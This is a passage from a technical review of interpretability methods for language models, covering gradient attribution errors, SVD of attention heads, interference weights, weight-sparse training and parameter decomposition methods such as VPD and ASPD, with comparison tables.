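| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 17.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
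| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | too costly | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | too costly | 48.7 |

Better estimates of a component's effect helped a lot on some tasks and little on others. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by its gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Comparing the correction with the original estimate can show where such errors are likely, so researchers can correct only the estimates that are in doubt.

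The same problem affects links between latents. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that removing one latent from a TopK SAE changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases. Standard attribution graphs hold the selection fixed, so they miss these switches. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, their typical error was 74% of the true change in the latents' activations, and predicting the new selection reduced it to 12%. But in a test of subject-verb agreement, the same correction made predictions of the model's output worse, because switching latents on and off exaggerated the change in the model's state.

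Gradients also underestimate components that can replace each other. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example in which attention divides its weight equally between two tokens that carry the same information. Lowering one token's score shifts weight to the other, so the output doesn't change. The gradient for token j's score is

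∂y/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is the weight on each token and g is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. If all the tokens with substantial weight have the same g, the gradient is close to zero. Removing one token at a time misses their importance too. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which either of two shots would have been fatal, so that neither soldier alone seems to have made a difference.

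Integrated gradients do not fully solve vanishing gradients, because the straight path they use can run through regions where the output barely changes. *EAP-GP* (2025) proposes a path that adapts to the model to avoid these regions.

Gradients can also overestimate effects. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both may depend on the same activation. Suppose the query is 4 times the activation and the key is 5 times the activation. If the activation is 3, the score is 12 × 15 = 180, and setting the activation to zero lowers the score by 180. The gradient of the score with respect to the activation is 120, so activation times gradient gives 360, twice the true effect.

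Edin and colleagues correct for this by halving the gradients of such products. When computing gradients, they also make the attention weights more even, so that tokens with the same information no longer cancel out. Their method performed best on a benchmark for finding circuits, but in Zhang and Wang's tests it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible because Edin and colleagues estimate the effect of changing several components together, while Zhang and Wang measured the effect of changing each one alone.

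## The case for decomposing weights

The weights determine how a model responds to every input. A gradient describes the model's response only near one input, and activations result from applying the weights to particular inputs.

Training changes a network only by changing its weights, so whatever the network has learned must be in them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a model that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that encode this fact may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector in parameter space, which has a dimension for every weight in the model. Subtracting that vector should change the output when the model uses the fact, but not otherwise.

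*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that decomposing weights requires fewer assumptions about how a model computes. A transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider layer, which may compute things that the original MLP could not. If researchers split the weights instead, any combination of the parts is still a set of weights for the original network. The same method works for attention and MLPs, because both consist of matrices.

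The difficulty is that a weight matrix may contain millions of numbers and has no obvious division into parts.

### Singular value decomposition

The standard way to split a matrix is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as

W = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ

Each term in the singular value decomposition (SVD) of W is a rank-one matrix that reads from direction vₖ and writes to direction uₖ with strength σₖ. The read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions. SVD needs no training or data, and the terms add up to exactly W.

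But there can't be more terms than W has rows or columns, so SVD can't separate mechanisms in superposition. Take the three directions in a plane from Shi and colleagues' example, 120 degrees apart, and suppose that each of three mechanisms reads one direction and writes the same direction. The full matrix is then

v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ = 1.5 I

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. SVD returns two terms, and any two directions at right angles would do equally well. Nothing in the matrix reveals the three mechanisms. To find them, an analyst would also need to know which inputs occur or what the network does with the result.

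SVD works better when a matrix has few jobs to do, as may be the case for a single attention head. Applied to a head's query-key matrix M, SVD splits the score for two tokens, hᵢᵀMhⱼ, into

scoreᵢⱼ = Σₖ σₖ(hᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · hⱼ)

A term is large only if one token contains the direction uₖ and the other contains vₖ. Several earlier studies found that these directions often match features, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, investigates why.

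Franco and colleagues trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, with one head that should attend from tokens containing feature A to tokens containing feature B. After training, A lined up with the first write direction of M and B with the first read direction. Both features also became orthogonal to all the others, which reduces interference. In a larger toy model with 100 features and 20 such pairs, all 40 paired features lined up with singular vectors. They also proved that a single pair aligns exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions.

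Nobody knows the true feature directions of a real language model, so they tested whether a few terms of the sum explain most of a head's attention, as alignment would imply. In Pythia-160M, when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, one to four terms were usually enough for the heads they studied. This was no longer true after they randomly rotated the singular vectors. The terms that mattered often had small singular values, so an analyst who kept only the terms with the largest values would have missed them.

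This evidence is indirect, because a few terms could explain a head's attention even if not every term is a feature. A head may also use more features than it has dimensions. When this happened in the toy model, some features shared directions, although most singular vectors still matched a feature.

### Interference weights

Superposition also makes the links between features hard to interpret. If one transcoder latent writes v₁ and a later one reads v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are two of the same three directions, their link has a weight of v₁ · v₂ = −0.5, whether or not it is useful to the model. Researchers call such links interference weights when they are useless or harmful.

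In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer. They fitted a transcoder to its MLP and calculated the weights of the links between tokens, positions, latents and output scores. This gave about 331 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters.

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After reading "IN", the model should predict "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because the other paths to the output don't promote "utions" enough.

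Turner and colleagues measured a link's effectiveness, an estimate of how much removing it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the prediction loss. The link to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective links from "IN", and it was harmful. The second most effective link from "IN" was to "E". Raw weights aren't always misleading, though. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest ones pointed to sensible continuations.

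Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the model that remained was not readable. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped on average, and keeping even 2% of all the weights would leave about twice as many numbers as the original model has.

Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of parts would give a sparser model. They expect splitting the weight matrices to produce similar interference, since the resulting parts also communicate through the residual state. Even in this tiny model, the weights alone were not enough to tell useful links from interference, so they also used hundreds of millions of tokens of text.

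### Sparse weights

Another way to reduce interference is to train a model with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most weights to be zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits they isolated for simple tasks often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, with a small number of understandable links between them. Making the weights sparser made the models less capable.

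Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether people can understand single weights in such models. Their method works as follows:

1. Set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Ask a language model for 100 short programs that describe what these places have in common, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".
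3. For each program, restore the weight only where the description is true, then only where it is false, and measure the loss both times.
4. Keep the best description and test it on new text.

Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring the weight where a description is true removes 9 of those units, and restoring it elsewhere removes 1, the description accounts for most of the weight's effect on the loss. A description passes if restoring the weight where it is true removes at least 75% of the added loss and restoring it elsewhere removes at most 25%. The description must also be false at no fewer than half of the positions, which rules out descriptions that fit almost everything.

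The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model of short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary model of short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

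Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12 to 31%, but the last column supports a more cautious range of about 10 to 15%. The numbers also vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, though the sparse models did better with every language model the researchers tested.

Weights can give more detail than activations. In the code model, one neuron responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights include separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But a weight's description covers only when the weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

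The main drawback of sparse training is the compute it needs. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. Studying a sparse model also doesn't explain the ordinary model that people use.

Yan and colleagues instead approximate each matrix of an existing model as the product of two sparse ones, W ≈ AB. Each unit between A and B connects to a few entries of the input and a few entries of the output. When they replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, this method needed a few thousand tokens to reach a low error, compared with about a million for transcoders. They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices. After they trained the nonzero entries further, the loss was 3.44. A model trained from scratch with equally sparse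 weights reached about the same loss (3.45) but used 140 times as many tokens.

On four simple tasks, Yan and colleagues needed fewer connections to preserve the model's behaviour with their units than with transcoder latents. Counting connections favours their method, which is designed to make them sparse. It's also unclear how much a short list of connections helps when many go to single entries of the residual state, which may not mean anything individually.

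Their method limits how many connections a unit has, but it doesn't require that only a few units matter on any one input. Parameter decomposition adds this requirement.

### From whole components to rank-one pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. It splits a network's weights into components, each with a value for every weight in the network. The components should add up to the original weights, and a few of them should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input. Each component should also be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and its matrices have low rank.

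Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the original network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate each component's contribution to the output.
2. Add up the k components with the largest contributions, and run the network with only these weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring this output closer to the original, bring their sum closer to the original weights, and make the active components simpler.

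Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tried APD on three toy networks with known mechanisms. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions over several layers. APD found the right mechanisms in all three, with small errors.

The method would be impractical for a language model, though. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the method works only for a narrow range of k. It also uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, and these estimates can be wrong.

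*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which take much less memory because each is stored as two vectors. It learns to predict how far each subcomponent can be reduced on a given input without changing the output, instead of estimating contributions with gradients. During training, it reduces the subcomponents that it predicts are unnecessary by random amounts and checks whether the output changes. Learning these predictions also removes the need to choose k.

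SPD found the mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks, and in two harder ones that APD could not handle in practice. One disadvantage is that SPD splits higher-rank mechanisms, and those that span several layers, into several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

In 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed local loss landscape decomposition, which also looks for parts in parameter space. Turner and colleagues describe it as learning groups of weights that can rebuild each example's loss gradient, with few groups active at a time. The method resembles Gradient Atoms but is meant to find circuits.

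### Adversarial parameter decomposition

The latest of these methods is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, from Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 paper. They were the first to apply parameter decomposition to a whole language model. VPD has four requirements:

- The parts must add up to the original weights.
- The model should need as few parts as possible on any one input.
- Removing any combination of the other parts, completely or partly, should leave the output unchanged.
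- Each part should be as simple as possible.

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ꜀ u꜀v꜀ᵀ + Δ

where subcomponent c reads the direction v꜀ and writes the direction u꜀. As in SVD, each term has rank one. But the directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more terms than W has rows or columns, so VPD can separate mechanisms in superposition. Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out.

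VPD trains a second neural network, the causal importance function, to decide which subcomponents matter. It predicts a number g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. A value of 1 means the model needs the whole subcomponent, and 0 means the model doesn't need it at all. Δ always has an importance of 0.

VPD tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1:

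W′ = Σ꜀ m꜀u꜀v꜀ᵀ + m_Δ Δ

If g is 1, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If g is 0.3, it can have any strength from 30% to 100%. The model should give almost the same output as before, whatever the masks are.

The masks have to vary independently because parts can cancel. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight of 2, and a decomposition splits this weight into 2, 5 and −5. For an input of 1, the output depends on which parts remain:

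| Parts that remain | Output |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 and −5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 |
| 2 and −5 | −3 |
| 2, 40% of 5, and −5 | −1 |

Removing 5 and −5 together changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary in a test that removed all supposedly unnecessary parts at once. Under such a test, a decomposition could contain any number of invented pairs like this. But removing just one of them changes the output, so VPD counts both as important and therefore favors the decomposition that has only the 2.

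A real model has too many combinations of masks to test them all. SPD tries random ones, while VPD also uses the gradient of the error with respect to the masks to search for those that increase the error most. This search is why VPD's name includes the word "adversarial".

The loss that VPD minimises has five terms:

L = β₁L_adv + β₂L_rand + β₃L_imp + β₄L_freq + β₅L_Δ

The weights β set how much each term counts.

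| Term | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L_adv | change in the output under the most damaging masks found | makes unimportant parts removable in any combination |
| L_rand | change in the output under random masks | same |
| L_imp | average over tokens of Σ꜀ g꜀ᵖ, for some p > 0 | keeps the number of important parts low |
| L_freq | average over tokens of Σ꜀ g꜀ᵖ log₂(1 + N꜀), where N꜀ is the sum of g꜀ᵖ over all tokens in the batch | splits parts that have several jobs |
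| L_Δ | squared size of Δ | makes the subcomponents add up to W |

The loss includes L_freq because a rank-one matrix can still do more than one job. Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents that did one thing when their reading was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. Suppose the model needs such a subcomponent at eight tokens in a batch, four for each job. Its share of L_freq, before averaging, is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. Two separate subcomponents, each needed at four tokens, would contribute 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19. L_imp is the same in both cases, so only L_freq pushes training towards the split.

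Although the parts consist only of weights, VPD needs data to find them. It has to preserve the model's output only on the training inputs, and its importance function uses the model's activations. A part that matters only on inputs missing from the training data may end up in Δ or merged with another part. This weakens the claim that a decomposition of weights holds on every input.

### Results on a small language model

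Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of which are outside the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. After training, about 10,000 of these were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token, or eight to nine per matrix.

Many subcomponents had clear roles. In the second layer's attention, one responded to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to newlines.

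The table shows how well the model predicts text when different subcomponents are active. All rows except the first leave out Δ. The last column gives the percentage of its full training compute that the original model had used when its loss matched that row's.

| Active subcomponents | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
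| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82% shows only that Δ is small, because no subcomponent is switched off. The rows that remove the unimportant subcomponents are a better test of the decomposition's quality. In those rows, the loss is 0.23 to 0.31 higher than the original, a numerically small increase that corresponds to losing the benefit of about 90% of training. The 205 subcomponents per token therefore explain much of what the model learned early in training but miss many of the later improvements.

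Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published result on this measure. When OpenAI replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents, the model recovered 10%. VPD gets a similar result while replacing every layer, but on a far smaller model. The comparison also assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

Shi and colleagues point out that parameter decomposition has been applied only to models with up to about 100 million parameters, which are far smaller than the Gemma 2 models with public SAEs. Two recent methods try to reduce the computation required. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen set of texts, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses activations to guide the decomposition.

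### Attention spread over several heads

VPD's results on attention are perhaps the best argument for decomposing weights, because the method can find a behaviour that several heads share. A layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all its heads, so a single subcomponent can read one direction from the state and write to the queries of every head. Key subcomponents work the same way.

Each head's score for two tokens is then a sum over pairs of subcomponents, a for the query and b for the key:

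scoreᵢⱼ = Σₐ,ᵦ (vₐ · hᵢ) × Sₐᵦ × (vᵦ · hⱼ)

The strength Sₐᵦ comes from the weights. It differs between heads, and it depends on the distance between the tokens because the model rotates queries and keys according to their position. Suppose the query subcomponent reads 2 and the key subcomponent reads 1.5. If Sₐᵦ is 0.8 for neighbouring tokens and −0.1 for tokens ten places apart, the pair adds 2.4 to the preceding token's score and subtracts 0.3 from the distant token's score.

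Many language models have a "previous-token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. In this model, one head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention there, but other heads in the layer do the same to a lesser extent. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair of subcomponents:

1. They started with the query subcomponent and the key subcomponent that had the largest weights. These were important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.
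2. They calculated how strongly the two interact at each distance. In several heads, the interaction was strong for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones.
3. They removed query subcomponents one at a time. Only the one from this pair made a noticeable difference: attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them.
4. On individual texts, they subtracted the pair's contribution from the scores. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in all the heads that had paid moderate or strong attention to them.

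The removal experiments are the most convincing evidence. The pair also has large weights in several heads, but that alone would be weak evidence, because VPD doesn't encourage subcomponents to stay within one head.

It is less clear why the model spreads this behaviour over several heads. Each head may copy different information from the previous token, since a single head can read only 128 of the state's 768 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the heads mostly read different directions, which fits this explanation, but the results differed only slightly from those for random matrices.

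The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, newlines and some common words, which makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Some heads attend to the most recent boundary and others to more distant ones. The previous-token head contributes to this behaviour too, so describing it by its most common attention pattern would miss part of what it does.

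A query subcomponent and a key subcomponent can also work together to detect a combination of words. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came before, as in "it is" or "there seems". This is because it interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there". After "he" or "they", neither is active, so the verb subcomponent has little effect. This behaviour is mostly in one head, with a smaller part in another, and it sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

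Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits that run through both attention and MLPs. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 55%. Removing two MLP subcomponents reduced this to 5% and made other closing symbols more likely. A circuit of 14 subcomponents still predicts ">" when all the others are off, but it fails when adversarial masks turn some of the others back on. For the shorter text "< u", a circuit selected with adversarial masks had 162 subcomponents.

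The links in these circuits come from gradients, which can underestimate effects that pass through attention. Each link shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one text, but not the rule connecting them. Finding that rule would require working out how subcomponents combine inside the MLP's neurons, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

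## Do weights need activations to be decomposed well?

VPD's developers announced it in May 2026 as more or less ready for large-scale use on models that people care about, but in their paper, Bushnaq and colleagues expect parameter decomposition to need further improvement as models get larger. *Weights Read and Write Features*, by Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, reports that VPD already fails on models with a few billion parameters. Cao and colleagues argue that there are many ways to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, and that the model's activations should narrow the choice.

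VPD uses activations to predict which parts matter, but it differs from Cao and colleagues' method in how it chooses between possible decompositions. For example, SVD can't find three mechanisms with directions 120 degrees apart in the matrix 1.5 I. To find them, VPD uses their effect on the model's final output, while Cao and colleagues use the vectors inside the model.

### One sparse code for states and weights

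Their method is called activation-supported parameter decomposition, or ASPD. Ideally, each subcomponent would affect, or depend on, only a few activation features. Testing this directly would mean removing parts one at a time and measuring the effect on every feature. With 36,864 subcomponents and as many features, there would be about 1.4 billion pairs to check at every training step. ASPD instead assigns one feature to each subcomponent and makes the two active at the same tokens:

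1. An encoder turns a residual state r into a sparse code s, as in an SAE.
2. A decoder rebuilds the state from s, which gives r̂.
3. Each entry of s also acts as a switch: g꜀ is 1 if s꜀ is positive, and 0 otherwise.
4. The subcomponents that are switched on rebuild the output of the weight matrix W from its input x:

ŷ = Σ꜀ g꜀(v꜀ · x)u꜀

All of these parts train together on the loss

L = ‖Wx − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²

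with each error scaled by the variance of its target. The first term is a local signal, because it compares vectors at the matrix itself. VPD's signal has to pass back from the model's final output through all the later layers.

Suppose each state in the example contains one of three features, along v₁, v₂ or v₃. If feature 1 is present with strength t, the matrix outputs 1.5tv₁. Subcomponent 1 has to produce this output on its own, so it becomes 1.5v₁v₁ᵀ. Likewise, the other two become 1.5v₂v₂ᵀ and 1.5v₃v₃ᵀ. ASPD can therefore find three parts that can't be identified from the weights alone.

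But these parts add up to 2.25 I instead of 1.5 I, and ASPD doesn't require them to add up to the original matrix. This matters for editing because subtracting subcomponent 1 from the matrix removes the response to feature 1 but also adds 0.75v₁ to the output whenever feature 2 is present with strength 1. ASPD would have switched subcomponent 1 off on that input, but an ordinary weight matrix can't switch parts off depending on the input.

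The three parts may also describe the data better than they describe the model. The matrix multiplies every vector by 1.5, whichever feature is present. If later layers treat the three features alike, the model has no separate mechanisms for them. Apollo Research raised the same objection to SAEs in its essay.

### The transcoder as a special case

A few changes turn ASPD into a transcoder. Let the encoder read the matrix's own input x, drop the term for rebuilding the state, and use v꜀ both to operate the switch and to read the input. Subcomponent c is then on exactly when v꜀ · x is positive, so

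ŷ = Σ꜀ ReLU(v꜀ · x)u꜀

This is the equation for a transcoder without biases. Cao and colleagues call it a PD (parameter decomposition) Transcoder. It replaces a single matrix and keeps the model's own neurons, whereas an ordinary transcoder replaces a whole MLP.

ASPD is more flexible than a transcoder because one direction can determine when a subcomponent acts and another can determine what it writes. Suppose a subcomponent should copy the second coordinate whenever the first is positive. At (1, −2), an ASPD subcomponent can switch on because of the 1 and write −2, but a transcoder latent that reads the second coordinate would stay off because −2 is negative.

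Whether a PD Transcoder decomposes the weights depends on how decomposition is defined. Bushnaq and colleagues require the parts to add up to the original matrix, which neither the PD Transcoder nor ASPD guarantees.

### ASPD and VPD on the same matrices

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on the first matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 small, the second matrix of an MLP in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They trained each method on 2 billion tokens, aiming for an average of 32 active subcomponents per token. They also tested VPD with ASPD's local loss added.

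Their tests measured three things:

- **Intruder score:** a language model sees four passages that activate a subcomponent and one that activates a different subcomponent, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.20.
- **Matching score:** a language model rates, from 1 to 3, how similar a subcomponent's passages are to those of the SAE latent it affects most. The score is the average rating minus the average for random pairs. The SAE is a separate one, trained on the matrix's output.
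- **Edit ratio:** the researchers choose an SAE latent and delete the subcomponents with the largest estimated effect on it. They measure what share of the total change in latents falls on the chosen one, and divide it by the share after deleting random subcomponents. A ratio of 1 is no better than random.

| Test | Model | ASPD | PD Transcoder | VPD | VPD with local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
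| Intruder | GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Intruder | Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Intruder | Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Matching | GPT-2 small | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Matching | Gemma-2-2B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Matching | Qwen-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Edit ratio | GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Edit ratio | Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
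| Edit ratio | Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

VPD did no better than guessing on the intruder test for Gemma and hardly better for Qwen. Its subcomponents were also redundant. On Gemma, the average overlap between the tokens that activated two of them was 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

ASPD's advantage over the PD Transcoder is much less consistent. The two are about equal on the intruder and matching tests on Qwen, and the PD Transcoder has a higher edit ratio on Gemma. ASPD leads most clearly on the intruder test on Gemma. Cao and colleagues suggest that the vectors inside an MLP contain too little of the model's information, which leaves a PD Transcoder with many nearly dead subcomponents. ASPD avoids this by reading the residual state.

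The edit ratio of 6.7 on Qwen overstates how precise the edits were, because nearly all of the change fell on latents other than the chosen one. That latent accounted for 5.3% of the total change with ASPD, 5.0% with the PD Transcoder and 2.0% with VPD. ASPD has a much higher ratio than the PD Transcoder mainly because deleting random ASPD subcomponents had a less concentrated effect.

These results don't show that VPD failed because it makes too little use of activation features. Adding the local loss helped VPD only slightly on the intruder test, and the PD Transcoder did well on GPT-2 and Qwen even though it doesn't learn to rebuild the residual state.

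VPD's requirements may be part of the reason. When Cao and colleagues made the PD Transcoder's parts add up to the original weights, its intruder score on Qwen fell from 0.60 to 0.36. When they instead required that removing inactive parts in random combinations leave the output unchanged, its scores on all three models fell to between 0.18 and 0.24. Removing this requirement from VPD with the local loss raised its scores slightly on the two larger models but lowered its score on GPT-2. Cao and colleagues still think the requirement is valuable in principle, because it should prevent feature splitting and let people edit parts independently.

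### Was the comparison fair to VPD?

Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves and checked some obvious objections. Bushnaq and colleagues had found that ignoring importance values below 0.1 improved VPD's intruder scores a lot, so that its subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder latents on their 67-million-parameter model. When Cao and colleagues applied the same filter, VPD's score on GPT-2 rose from 0.37 to 0.53, about the same as the PD Transcoder's, but it reached only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. A version of VPD that adjusted its sparsity during training also did poorly on the larger models.

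Other choices by Cao and colleagues may have hurt VPD's results. Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning the sparsity penalty and both learning rates for each new model, but Cao and colleagues list the same values for all three models. They also used 24,576 subcomponents for GPT-2's matrix, while Bushnaq and colleagues used 3,072 for a matrix of the same size. Bushnaq and colleagues say VPD isn't very sensitive to this number but works best with no more than about twice as many subcomponents as it needs. For Gemma and Qwen, Cao and colleagues used an importance function half as wide as the one Bushnaq and colleagues used on their much smaller model.

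Testing one matrix at a time may be a bigger problem. A single matrix in a deep model may have little effect on the final output, and VPD learns only from that output. When VPD decomposes every matrix together, the subcomponents have to account for everything the model does, which gives VPD a stronger signal. Cao and colleagues describe settings for running VPD on the whole of GPT-2 small, but report no scores for it.

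The tests also favour methods that resemble SAEs. Two of the three use an SAE to judge the subcomponents, and none measures how well the model predicts text when it runs with only the active subcomponents. A decomposition could score well on all three without being faithful to the model.

One argument in the October 2026 version of Bushnaq and colleagues' paper applies to ASPD, which that version does not discuss. They imagine a decomposition with a separate part for every training input, active only on that input. It could reproduce every output perfectly and still reveal nothing about how the model works. ASPD's limit on the number of subcomponents rules out this extreme case, but not milder ones, in which many narrow parts replace one general mechanism. VPD's requirement that inactive parts be removable in any combination is meant to prevent both cases.

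### A known circuit in GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, using 442,368 subcomponents. They looked for a circuit that researchers had mapped in 2022 at the level of whole attention heads. The circuit completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

One head in this circuit attends from the second "John" to "went", the word that followed the first "John". ASPD found a query subcomponent that responds to names and a key subcomponent that responds to tokens after a name. Deleting both from the weights removed this attention pattern. Another head attends from the final "to" to the second "John", and its output helps later heads avoid repeating that name. Its key subcomponent responds more strongly to names that have appeared before, and deleting this and the paired query subcomponent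 greatly weakened the pattern.

These edits, which don't depend on an SAE or a language model as judge, show that the subcomponents contribute to heads with known roles. But Cao and colleagues already knew which heads to examine, and they studied one prompt. They found no subcomponent specific to "Mary". They also found several similar subcomponents for tokens after a name, which they say may be feature splitting.

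### Using weights to explain SAE latents

Weights can also help explain activation features that researchers have already found. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each SAE latent's directions with the model's weights, without running any text. They look at four things:

- which input tokens have vectors that match the latent's read direction;
- which output tokens the latent's write direction makes more likely;
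- how the write changes the queries in each head of the next layer, and so what a token looks for;
- how the write changes the keys, and so how much attention a token attracts.

One latent in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and if it promotes a few tokens much more than the rest. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B met these criteria when judged by output tokens. These shares depend on the cut-offs Liu and Deng chose, although the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the cut-offs.

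In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents in the early layers passed the test on output tokens, but many passed the test on input tokens. The pattern was reversed in late layers. An analyst who checked only which output tokens the latents promote would therefore miss the role of many early latents.

Liu and Deng tested the predictions by removing latents while the models ran. For each semantic latent, they also removed a non-semantic one of matched size that was active at the same position. Removing the semantic latent changed the score of its top token more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on layer and model. The direct link from a latent to its predicted token is therefore real, but for most latents it isn't clear enough for them to count as semantic. Those latents may act through attention or later MLPs, but the comparison with queries and keys covers only the next layer.

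### Decomposing only what a chosen text uses

Another way to narrow the choice of parts is to look only for mechanisms the model uses on certain texts. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD, the predecessor of VPD, to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of these three in the original weights made the correct sport much less likely, with little effect on other examples. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected only the link from athlete to sport.

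So little text may not determine the parts uniquely. If every vector in the chosen text lies along (1, 0), a subcomponent that reads (1, 0) and one that reads (1, 5) behave identically on it. On a different text with the vector (0, 1), the first reads 0 and the second reads 5.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by Vigouroux and Sharkey, addresses this by training on the chosen text and ordinary text together. As in VPD, a remainder Δ contains whatever the subcomponents leave out. On the chosen text, training adversarially weakens Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on. Training penalizes active subcomponents on both kinds of text, which pushes mechanisms the chosen text doesn't need into Δ.

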